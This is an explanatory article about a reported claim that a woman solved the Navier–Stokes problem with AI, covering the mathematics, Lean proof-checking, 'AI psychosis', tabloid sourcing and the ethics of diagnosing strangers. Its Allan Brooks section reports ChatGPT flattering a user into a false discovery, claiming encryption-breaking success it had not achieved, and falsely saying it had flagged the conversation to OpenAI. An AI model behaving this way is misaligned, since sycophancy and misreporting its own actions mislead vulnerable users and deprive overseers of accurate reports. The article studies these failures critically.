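# A Russian woman's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes equations with AI, and the suspicion of "AI psychosis"

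## The Navier–Stokes problem and the meaning of "AI psychosis"

In January 2026 a woman named Eva Moss wrote on social media that she had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes equations and mysteries of black holes. Baza, a Russian Telegram channel, cited scientists who called her proofs a neural network's hallucinations and suggested that she had "AI psychosis".

Several terms in that exchange can mislead a newcomer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids, and engineers have calculated with them for about two centuries. The famous problem about them, which was still open in January 2026, is not to solve them in the ordinary sense. "Hallucination" has different meanings for software and for people, and "AI psychosis" is not a medical diagnosis.

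### The equations

For a fluid that keeps its volume when squeezed, which is roughly true of water, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The unknowns are the velocity $u(x,t)$, which gives the speed and direction of the fluid at each point $x$ and time $t$, and the pressure $p(x,t)$. The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid, as Charles Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, explains. (The density is constant, so it drops out.)

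The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. The term $\partial u/\partial t$ is the change in velocity at a fixed point. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ is the change in a parcel's velocity because it has moved. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow stretch of river, even if the flow at each point stays the same over time. The right side contains the forces. The term $\nu\,\Delta u$ is friction between neighbouring layers of fluid, which evens out differences in velocity. The viscosity $\nu$ is large for honey and small for water. The term $-\nabla p$ pushes fluid from high pressure towards low, and $f$ is any force from outside, such as gravity. The second equation, $\nabla\cdot u = 0$, means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it.

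Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from $(u\cdot\nabla)u$, because the velocity multiplies its own rate of change. If the velocity doubles everywhere, this term quadruples, while the friction term only doubles. In a fast flow, the term that can sharpen the motion may therefore outgrow the one that smooths it. The central question is whether friction is always enough to keep the flow smooth.

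Leonhard Euler published the frictionless version of the equations in 1757, Claude-Louis Navier added friction in 1822, and George Stokes presented the equations in 1845, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Уравнения, по которым считают* (2026) ("The equations people calculate with").

### What the Clay Institute asked

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and put $1 million on each. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of them, and Fefferman wrote its official description. It concerns flows in three dimensions that start out smooth, meaning that one can differentiate the velocity any number of times and never meet a jump or a kink. A solver had to prove one of four statements:

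- **A.** In unbounded space, with no external force, every smooth starting velocity that dies away fast enough at great distances leads to a flow that stays smooth for all time and keeps its energy bounded.
- **B.** The same holds, again with no force, for flows that repeat themselves in every direction like a wallpaper pattern. (Repetition removes any worry about what happens at infinity.)
- **C.** In unbounded space there is at least one smooth starting velocity, together with a smooth external force, for which no such flow exists for all time.
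- **D.** The same breakdown occurs for some repeating flow, again with a smooth force allowed.

A and B are claims about every possible flow, while a single example would prove C or D. C and D also allow an outside force, so C is not the exact denial of A. A breakdown that depends on that force would prove C but leave open what happens without it.

Mathematicians have long known that a smooth initial flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Fefferman notes that if the flow cannot continue smoothly beyond some moment, its velocity becomes unbounded as that moment approaches. This breakdown is called a singularity, or blow-up. No real liquid moves infinitely fast, so at a singularity the equations, which treat the fluid as continuous rather than made of molecules, no longer describe anything physical.

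In two dimensions solutions always stay smooth, and in three they do if the starting velocity is small enough. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weaker, averaged sense, which permits velocities that are not smooth. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later showed that any singular points of a suitable weak solution are too sparse to fill even a curve in space and time. These partial results did not decide between the alternatives, which remained open until September 2026, eight months after Moss's posts, when OpenAI published a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

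### Why "solving the equations" is the wrong description

The Clay problem is whether smooth flows always stay smooth or some flow breaks down. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a yes-or-no question, which is about right. Solving an equation usually means finding the unknown, but a formula for one well-behaved flow, however ingenious, does not settle the Clay problem. Anyone can find such a solution in easy cases. For example, a fluid at rest, with $u = 0$ everywhere and no force, satisfies both equations. Computers produce approximate solutions for aircraft wings, weather forecasts and blood flow, and did so long before anyone settled the Clay problem.

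One can write down any number of "solutions" to the equations. Any velocity field that satisfies the second equation can be put into the first with any pressure, and if whatever is left over is called $f$, the equations hold by construction, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out. The hard part of statement C is to do this with a velocity that becomes infinite while the leftover force stays smooth. So "I have solved the Navier–Stokes equations" could describe a routine calculation or a historic theorem. A mathematician would first ask which of the four statements the author has proved.

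Answering the yes-or-no question also does little for engineers, who need numbers for a particular wing or artery. The article in Троицкий вариант — Наука explains that the September result will not make those calculations easier.

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a paper must address the specific questions in the official description to be a candidate; work on closely related science is not enough. For Navier–Stokes, a resolution in either direction counts. The institute accepts no direct submissions. A solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or in an outlet that the institute approves under relaxed conditions, and at least two years must then pass while other mathematicians examine it. The solution must also have won general acceptance before the institute considers appointing a committee of at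 least three people, including at least two experts in the field, to review it in detail.

A social media post does not start this process, even if its proof is correct. According to the rules, a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable" to anyone following the subject, so an outsider has less reason to fear that a correct proof would go unread. The rules date from 2018, when software for checking proofs was much less developed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 2026) acknowledged this but held that the underlying principles remain valid, and that they concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

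### Why simple proofs fail

Anyone who sets out to prove A or B soon reaches for energy. With no external force, every smooth solution obeys

$$\frac12\int |u(x,T)|^2\,dx \;+\; \nu\int_0^T\!\!\int |\nabla u|^2\,dx\,dt \;=\; \frac12\int |u(x,0)|^2\,dx.$$

The first term is the kinetic energy at time $T$, and the second is the energy lost to friction by then. Together they equal the energy at the start, so the kinetic energy can never exceed its initial value. This does not rule out the speed becoming infinite, because a very small region can move very fast with very little energy.

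A symmetry of the equations makes this precise. If $u(x,t)$ is a solution with no external force, then so is

$$u_\lambda(x,t) = \lambda\,u(\lambda x, \lambda^2 t)$$

for any positive number $\lambda$, with pressure $\lambda^2 p(\lambda x,\lambda^2 t)$. To check it, count powers of $\lambda$. A derivative in time brings out a factor $\lambda^2$ and a derivative in space a factor $\lambda$, so each term of the first equation grows by exactly $\lambda^3$, and they still balance. The viscosity has not changed, so this is the same fluid. The energy does change. Squaring the velocity gives $\lambda^2$, but the flow now occupies a volume smaller by $\lambda^3$, so the new energy is $1/\lambda$ of the original.

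With $\lambda = 10$, the new flow is ten times smaller, moves ten times as fast, evolves in a hundredth of the time and carries a tenth of the energy. Suppose a flow could spend its first second turning part of itself into such a miniature, which then did the same at its own scale. After $n$ rounds, the speed would be up by a factor of $10^n$ and the energy required would be down by the same factor. The rounds would last 1 second, 0.01 seconds, 0.0001 seconds and so on, so infinitely many would finish in about 1.01 seconds. A limit on total energy cannot rule this out, because each round needs less energy than the last, but whether a fluid can really behave this way is a separate question.

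The same calculation shows why two dimensions are easier. There the flow's area shrinks by $\lambda^2$, which cancels the $\lambda^2$ from the velocity, so a miniature has as much energy as the original. In three dimensions the energy is supercritical, meaning that its bound gives less control at smaller scales, where a singularity would form. Grujić describes the result as a "scaling gap". Even the weakest known conditions for ruling out a singularity involve quantities that stay the same under rescaling, while the bounds that mathematicians can prove are at the level of energy. One of these unchanged quantities is the integral of $|u|^3$. Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák showed that, without an external force, a flow stays smooth if this integral stays bounded. *Quantitative bounds for critically bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (Tao, 2019) turned their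 theorem into explicit estimates. For an arbitrary large flow, though, the energy bound does not guarantee that the integral stays bounded.

All this was a rule of thumb until Terence Tao (2014) proved it as a theorem in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*. Tao combined the troublesome term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ with the pressure and replaced the result with a carefully chosen average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The altered equation conserves energy in the same way, and the averaged term obeys essentially all the standard estimates on the size of the original. Tao then constructed a smooth solution of the altered equation that blows up in finite time.

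Any attempted proof of A that uses only the energy identity and the standard estimates must contain an error, because every line of it would apply equally well to Tao's altered equation, where the conclusion is false. A referee can use this test before finding the faulty line. The test does not apply to attempts at C or D, which try to show a breakdown. Tao wrote at the time that his construction made him more inclined to believe that the true equations break down too, if only for a very small set of starting conditions.

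Wrong solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem were common well before chatbots could write them. When Scientific American covered Tao's result, it reported that purported proofs of smoothness surfaced every few months and that each had so far had a fatal flaw.

### How Lean checks a proof

Refereeing a long proof is slow, and software can now do part of the work. The program mathematicians use most is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of checked results for Lean.

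A complete Lean theorem can fit on one line. This one comes from Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The word after `theorem` is a name the author chooses. The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which makes Lean work out both sides and check that they agree. If the 4 were changed to a 5, Lean would reject the line. The proof of a research theorem may be many thousands of lines long, but Lean still accepts it only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Checking a proof this way requires running Lean, and a chatbot can write that its proof "compiles in Lean" without having done so.

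According to its manual, Lean can establish that the statement before the `:=` sign has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* cautions that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, though the formula may have nothing to do with the real Riemann hypothesis.

For example, suppose a formal version of statement C of the Navier–Stokes problem omitted the requirement that the external force be smooth. The theorem would then be trivial. If $u$ and $p$ are smooth, every other term in the first equation must be smooth too, so there can be no smooth solution when the force is not smooth. Lean would accept the proof, but nobody would have learned anything about fluids from it. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it rests on with Fefferman's text. That is much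 less work than checking the proof, which is why Lean is useful.

Milder mismatches do occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For AI-generated code in particular, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends running some tests before taking "checked in Lean" as a sign that a theorem is correct.

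### Hallucination, delusion and "AI psychosis"

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Its output can be fluent but false. AI researchers call this a hallucination, a term that describes the text and not the mind of the person who asked for it. In mathematics, a hallucination might be a proof that has the right vocabulary and layout but includes a step that does not follow from the one before.

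*A Journey into "AI Psychosis"*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, defines psychosis as a loss of contact with reality. Psychosis can involve hallucinations, delusions and disorganised thought, such as speech that conveys very little. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a person's experience of a sight, sound or other sensation that is not real.

A delusion is a fixed false belief that someone holds against strong contrary evidence. A person who trusts a faulty proof because a chatbot praised it, and who lacks the training to check it, has made a mistake. The belief might be a delusion only if they still hold it after seeing good evidence against the proof, and even then only an examination of the person could settle the question.

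"AI psychosis" is a popular label for delusions that arise or grow while someone uses a chatbot. According to McGill OSS, it appeared on Reddit and other social media before journalists took it up, and academic papers followed, many not yet peer-reviewed. Some researchers criticize the label. Nobody has shown that talking to a chatbot causes psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. In a common model of psychotic illness, stress acts on existing vulnerabilities, and a chatbot may be one source of stress among others. The label also leaves out other kinds of harm, such as emotional dependence, and some scientists prefer the broader phrase "digital adverse event".

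The label "AI psychosis" comes up when somebody announces a great discovery made with AI because delusions of grandeur can include the belief that one has found a world-changing scientific theory, and a chatbot will readily help to write it up. Yet a grand claim is not a symptom in itself, since it may be true or an honest error. Baza attributed two remarks to scientists, that the proof is a hallucination and that its author has "AI psychosis", and these need different evidence. A specialist who has the text can test the first. Bad mathematics cannot establish the second, and the author has no publicly known diagnosis.

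In discussions of AI psychosis, researchers worry most about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. McGill OSS attributes it to companies' commercial interest in keeping people using their products. A sycophantic chatbot confirms a delusion that a therapist would gently question while supporting the patient. Over a long conversation, this can lead to a delusional spiral, in which the user and model reinforce a false belief as the user proposes an idea, the model praises and extends it, and the user responds with a bolder one.

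Researchers in London tested how readily this happens by posing as users with delusions in conversations with eight language models. They used sixteen scenarios of twelve turns each, half with openly delusional messages and half with subtler ones. Every model went along with the delusions at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's responses were the least harmful and Gemini 2.5 Flash's the most. In April 2026, the McGill writer repeated one of the subtler conversations with newer versions of those two. Claude soon broke off and urged him to call a crisis line, while Gemini still went along with the story. The users in these tests were role-played, so the results are evidence of how chatbots respond to delusional messages but don't measure how often real users come to harm.

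## The claim of January 2026 and the scientists' response

Baza is the only known source for Eva Moss's announcement and the scientists' response. Searches in Russian and English found neither her posts nor Baza's item about them, and no other outlet appears to have covered the story. The social network, the exact date and the AI system are unknown, as is whether Moss published a manuscript or only announced a result. It is also unclear whether Baza named the scientists, what they work on, and whether they had read a proof before commenting. No reply from Moss has surfaced. Baza's item may have answered some of these questions.

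The most important thing missing is a manuscript, without which nobody can tell which of the four Clay statements Moss had in mind, if any. "Mysteries of black holes" is even vaguer, because physics has no official list of them. The phrase might refer to what happens to information that falls into a black hole, what lies at its centre, or something else.

### Baza as a source

Baza is a tabloid that publishes on Telegram. When police raided its offices in July 2025, it had more than 1.6 million subscribers and ranked 15th among Russian Telegram news channels, according to *Police raid offices of leading Russian Telegram channel* by the Russian state outlet RT. RT also noted that Baza often cites anonymous police sources. In *Security services turn on unruly tabloid*, written for the independent outlet The Bell, Kasyanchuk wrote that the security agencies had "fed" the channel for years and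 counted it among Russia's "relatively loyal publications".

Baza allegedly paid some of those police sources. Meduza's *Russian authorities raid popular Telegram channel with law enforcement ties* (2025) reported that, according to investigators, officials in three regions uncovered unauthorized disclosures of restricted information that later appeared on Telegram. The authorities charged Gleb Trifonov, Baza's editor-in-chief since 2022, and the producer Tatyana Lukyanova with bribery. Both denied it at first, according to The Moscow Times' *Baza Head Editor Gleb Trifonov Formally Charged With Bribery* (2025). By the time the case reached a Moscow court, they had admitted guilt and were cooperating with investigators, according to Говорит Москва's *Дело журналистов Telegram-канала Baza поступило в Савёловский суд Москвы* ("The case of the Baza journalists has reached Moscow's Savyolovsky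 court"). Their trial began behind closed doors in July 2026, Kommersant reported. That September, a court in Krasnoyarsk sentenced a former policeman to four years in a penal colony. Investigators said he had taken 140,500 roubles (under $2,000) from the two journalists, according to Lenta.ru's *Суд наказал экс-полицейского за разглашение информации журналистам Baza* (2026) ("Court punishes ex-policeman for disclosing information to Baza journalists").

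The item on Moss therefore appeared while the criminal case was pending, though nothing connects the two. Paying policemen for stories is a crime, but the investigators complained that restricted information had leaked, which suggests that at least some of what Baza bought was genuine. That is a reason to take the channel fairly seriously on police matters, but it has no obvious bearing on how well Baza chooses or quotes experts on partial differential equations.

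An editor has good reason to withhold the name of a policeman who risks prison by leaking a file, but a mathematician who thinks a stranger's proof is wrong runs no comparable risk. Without the name, readers can't find out whether the person works on fluids, ask which line of the proof fails, or check that the quotation is accurate. A quotation from an unnamed scientist in Baza is reasonable evidence that somebody made the remark but weak evidence that it is true, and weaker still if the remark is about someone's health and the speaker is, say, a physicist.

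### Four separate statements

The reported exchange mixes four statements: that Moss made the claim, that her proofs are wrong, that an AI model wrote them, and that she is ill. Each needs different evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

Baza is the only source for Moss's posts. The posts themselves, with their dates and context, would be better evidence that she made the claim and would help show what she meant. Baza's report is probably enough to establish that she made it, since a tabloid gains little by inventing a public post that its readers could look up. But Baza could easily have shortened or sharpened her wording, and with this problem the wording determines what she claimed.

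To show that Moss's proofs are wrong, a specialist needs the text and has to find a fault in it, such as a step that does not follow or a theorem that matches none of the four Clay statements. A claimed proof of smoothness might also fail Tao's test. No such finding is public.

In January 2026 it was still reasonable to expect the claim to be wrong. *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) noted that month that the prize was unclaimed, and purported solutions had been failing for years. A proof by an unknown author was very likely wrong, but that likelihood does not refute it, and scientists can mistake it for a refutation even when they speak under their own names. On 9 September 2026 Sergei Yershov, who heads a testing laboratory at the Lavrentyev Institute of Hydrodynamics in Siberia, doubted that AI could produce a correct solution to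 the Navier–Stokes problem, RT's Russian-language service reported. The same day, Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI had put thousands of AI agents on the question. Yershov's doubt was about what AI could do in general, which is different from finding a faulty step. The proof of statements C and D that OpenAI published that month barely raises the chance that Moss was right eight months earlier, but it does mean that a proof cannot be dismissed just because a neural network wrote it.

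Chat logs, or a plain description by Moss of how she worked, could show whether a model wrote the proofs. The claim that one did has somewhat better support than the claim of error because, according to Baza, Moss herself said that she had used AI. But "with AI" could mean that a chatbot produced every line, or that it tidied the prose of an argument she had worked out by hand. The scientists' word "hallucination" fits only if the false passages came from the model, and style alone is a poor guide to whether they did.

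Determining whether Moss is ill requires a clinical examination, and she has no publicly known diagnosis. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, had a patient and her medical history when they published a case of psychosis during chatbot use. Baza's scientists are not known to have examined Moss or seen her medical history.

### Why a bad AI proof is not a symptom

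Even if the scientists were right about the mathematics and a chatbot wrote every line of it, it would not follow that Moss was ill. A hallucinated proof is a product of the model and the prompt. A well person and a person in the middle of a psychotic episode could type the same request and get the same false theorem, so the theorem is very weak evidence about the mental state of the person who asked for it.

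It also doesn't help to point out that the author is an amateur. A 23-year-old with no mathematical education gave ChatGPT a problem of Paul Erdős's that had been open for about 60 years, and the model found a proof in 80 minutes, according to Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) ("How ChatGPT solved a problem that mathematicians had struggled with for 60 years"). Terence Tao confirmed the result. Before anyone had checked the proof, the announcement would have looked much like a mistaken one, since it involved an untrained person, a famous name and a chatbot. The mathematics distinguished it from a mistake, not the amateur's state of mind.

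People can also hold a false belief very strongly without being deluded. *Folie a machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses religion to illustrate the range. Ordinary belief is at one end, and the belief that one is Jesus is at the other. Between them is the over-valued belief of someone so devout that they fast until their health suffers, or give away so much money that they struggle to pay the rent, but still mostly function. A mistaken belief in one's own proof could fall anywhere along this range. An announcement on social media isn't enough to place it, because that requires knowing how the person lives and how they react when somebody shows them the error.

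An argument from base rates could support almost any conclusion without a real count of the people who announce a great discovery by honest mistake. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives its author's rough estimate of the yearly incidence of "AI psychosis" as between 1 in 10,000 on a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 on a strict one. The higher figure gives 100 people in every million. Suppose, very generously, that all 100 announce a great discovery, and that some others in the same million announce one because a chatbot praised their idea and they could not check the mathematics. Using invented numbers for this second group, if there are 1,000 of them, about 9% of the people making such announcements are ill, and if there are only 10, the share is about 91%.

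Whoever spoke of "AI psychosis" may also not have meant it clinically. People now use the phrase so loosely that Elon Musk applied it to himself while praising AI in October 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Says He's Been Struggling With AI Psychosis*). A scientist tired of receiving chatbot-written theories might use it to mean "carried away". But readers of a news item can't hear the tone, and many of them will take the phrase literally when it comes from a scientist and refers to a named person.

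### Diagnosing a stranger

American psychiatrists have a rule about this, which goes back to the presidential election of 1964. That year the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said that he was not. The magazine printed many of their comments, some of which diagnosed Goldwater, although he had not been their patient. He lost the election, sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

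In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now known as the Goldwater Rule. Psychiatrists may share their general knowledge of psychiatric issues with the public, but it is unethical for them to offer a professional opinion on a particular person in the news unless they have examined that person and have proper authorization to speak. A psychiatrist who had never met Moss would break the rule by telling Baza that she had a psychotic illness, and so would one who had examined her but lacked permission to discuss it. The rule covers private citizens as well as politicians, and it expressly includes people who have disclosed information about themselves through public media, such as someone whose posts end up in the news.

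The rule applies to the association's members, and there is no sign that Baza's scientists belonged to it, so they probably broke no professional code. The reasons behind the rule still apply to them, and in one respect more strongly, because people without clinical training are even less able to tell a delusion from a mistake.

One of those reasons is accuracy. Unlike a stranger reading posts, an examining psychiatrist can ask how long the belief has lasted, whether the person is sleeping, what drugs or medicines they take and whether anything like this has happened before. The psychiatrist can also question the belief and see how the person responds.

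Another is the harm done by a wrong answer, or by a right one published without permission. Goldwater had a national platform and could afford to sue, but a private person has much less chance of correcting the record. The label may come up whenever an employer or a neighbour searches for her name. Denying it may not help, because people with psychosis often do not recognise that they are ill, and readers who already believe the label can take a denial as further proof. The label can also harm other people, since someone worried about their own chatbot use may be slower to mention it to a doctor if they have seen the same worry used to ridicule a stranger.

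There is a serious reply to all this, which is that silence can do harm as well. A person in a delusional spiral may be hearing nothing but agreement from the chatbot, and an outsider who names the danger might be the first to interrupt it. If the person then sees a doctor earlier than they otherwise would have, a breach of etiquette seems a small price. (Some American psychiatrists made a related argument about Donald Trump, claiming a duty to warn the public. That argument depended on the power of a president's office and does not carry over to a private citizen.)

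The reply is a good argument for speaking to the person, but a much weaker one for speaking to a news channel. A relative who sees that someone hasn't slept for days can ask them to see a professional and help them arrange it. A scientist who receives a faulty proof can write back and point to the line that fails, which gives the sender a reason to doubt the chatbot without judging anyone's mind. General warnings are useful too, and the Goldwater Rule permits them. A psychiatrist could have told Baza's readers how chatbots reinforce false beliefs and when to seek help, without mentioning Moss. Putting her name next to "AI psychosis" in front of more than a million subscribers adds little except embarrassment, which is at least as likely to drive a person away from help as towards it.

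## Allan Brooks: how a long conversation produced a false mathematical discovery

No transcript of Eva Moss's work with AI has surfaced, but Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter on the outskirts of Toronto, handed over the full transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. In May 2025 Brooks, who was 47 and had not finished high school, came to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times analysed the transcript, which is more than 3,000 pages long, in an August 2025 investigation that also appeared as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published his own analysis of the transcript that October.

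### Three weeks in May 2025

Brooks had been asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), he recalled asking whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. On 6 May his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms.

The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Brooks said that current models of the world seemed to him to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful", although relativity has treated the world as four-dimensional for more than a century. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, saw this as a turning point, when ChatGPT's replies went from mostly straightforward and accurate to flattering.

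By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT had called a vague idea Brooks had about time and numbers "revolutionary". When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

Five days into the conversation, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. The theory also got a name, Chronoarithmics. Its central claim was that numbers are not static but can "emerge" over time. That description doesn't explain how to add two such numbers, but ChatGPT suggested uses for the theory in logistics, astronomy, quantum physics and cryptography.

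Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack the encryption that protects payments and private messages. When these made little headway, it reported success anyway. This was a second turning point because, if the result was true, the internet was in danger and Brooks had a duty to warn people. He sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT attributed the others' silence to the seriousness of the findings, and later told Brooks that a national security agency was probably watching him.

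Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. He skipped meals, stayed up late and got up early to continue. He wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Brooks still wanted a qualified person to judge the work, and the experts' silence puzzled him. He asked ChatGPT again whether it might all be a hallucination, and it answered, "The work is sound." Then he described the theory and what it could supposedly do to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance of it being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can generate convincing but false narratives. Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which conceded the point after a long exchange.

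Gemini had rated a summary as implausible without checking any mathematics. This is a good way to catch most false discoveries, but it would also reject a true one that sounded strange. Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas and programs for the Times, said they blurred precise technical terms with informal meanings of the same words, which is a warning sign to a mathematician.

### How the belief grew

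The false discovery began with ChatGPT agreeing with Brooks. Adler ran classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on a sample of 200 messages from the conversation. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built and released the classifiers earlier in 2025. Zeff (2025) reports in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that the user was unique. These figures would mean more next to the same scores for an ordinary conversation, since chatbots agree most of the time in those too. Ordinary requests, though, rarely call for telling users that they are unique.

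ChatGPT then put Brooks's ideas into technical language that he could not check. Tao pointed out that long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look rigorous whether or not they are. Such replies can mislead trained readers too. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each to see whether chatbots would resist or encourage disordered thinking. One of the assistants who graded the conversations at first thought that GPT-5 was encouraging a delusion, because its language was so elaborate. A closer reading showed that the replies kept repeating the same content. A user discussing a new theory could easily mistake such elaboration for progress.

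Each claim also became the basis for the next. A language model writes a reply by continuing the conversation so far, or as much of it as the model can take in at once. It keeps no separate record of which statements anyone has checked. Once the conversation included the claim that the encryption had been broken, that claim shaped later replies just as the definition of pi did. ChatGPT had written most of the words, so it was mostly continuing its own output. Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors, who keep adding to a scene. After ChatGPT had spent days building up a supposedly world-changing theory, advising Brooks to get some sleep and talk to a friend would have ended the scene.

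The Times reporters tested this by giving excerpts from the conversation to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet Gemini had rejected the theory when Brooks presented all of it in one opening message. The comparison is imperfect because Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini and would have described the theory in his own way, but it suggests that the history of a conversation can matter more than which chatbot is used.

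The last part of the process was reassurance. Brooks was right to ask for checks, but he kept asking the system that had produced the claims. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose he starts out giving the theory odds of one in a million, and thinks that ChatGPT is twice as likely to reassure him if the theory is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each reassurance doubles the odds, so after $n$ of them they are

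$$10^{-6}\times 2^{n}.$$

After 20 reassurances the odds are about even, and after 27 he is more than 99% sure. But if ChatGPT would reassure him whether he is right or wrong, its answers carry no information, and after 50 of them he should still put his chances at one in a million. His arithmetic would be correct, but he would have overestimated how reliable ChatGPT's answers are.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with simulated users who always updated their beliefs rationally. The researchers varied how sycophantic the chatbot was and counted a run as catastrophic if the user ever became more than 99% confident of something false. Catastrophic runs were very rare with an impartial chatbot and became more common as sycophancy increased. Hallucination without sycophancy could also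 mislead the user, but false statements that favoured the user's view did so significantly more often. So a person can end up in a spiral without being gullible or irrational, although the simulation can't show that Brooks reasoned rationally.

ChatGPT continued to mislead Brooks after he had stopped believing in the theory. He told it that somebody had to report the episode to OpenAI. Extracts from Adler's post in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) show that ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for review, and a few hours later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". It could do neither. When Brooks demanded proof, ChatGPT described the same imaginary procedure in more detail, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's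 study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that he found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

### Training, memory and long conversations

Chatbots flatter people partly because companies train them to produce more of the kinds of replies that human raters prefer. Toner noted that users tend to like being told that they are great, so it is easy to make chatbots too flattering. The problem is worse in mathematics, because a rater who cannot follow a proof can only judge whether it looks like a good one. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that both human raters and the programs trained to imitate them favour persuasive but untruthful answers.

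OpenAI had seen some of the effects before Brooks asked about pi. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe, according to a later Times article quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis*. The company's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for psychological distress in conversations. In April OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so much that they complained, and within days it said it had restored an earlier version. This did not solve the problem, since Brooks's conversation began the following month.

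It is disputed whether OpenAI was also training ChatGPT to keep people talking. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford who read parts of the transcript, noticed its urgency and cliffhangers. He speculated that these came from thrillers and film scripts in the training data, or from an effort to keep users engaged. Andrea Vallone, then a safety research lead at OpenAI, answered that the company wanted people to come back regularly but not to stay for hours. The transcript can't settle this because it doesn't show what OpenAI rewarded in training.

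A user who doubts a long conversation can open a new one and ask again, as Brooks in effect did with Gemini. Memory can remove this simple safeguard. In February 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, on by default, that carries information from past chats into new ones, so a fresh chat is, as Toner put it, "actually not fresh". Reports of delusional conversations rose at about the same time, though that is weak evidence that memory caused them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less effective in long chats.

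### Tests of sycophancy in mathematics

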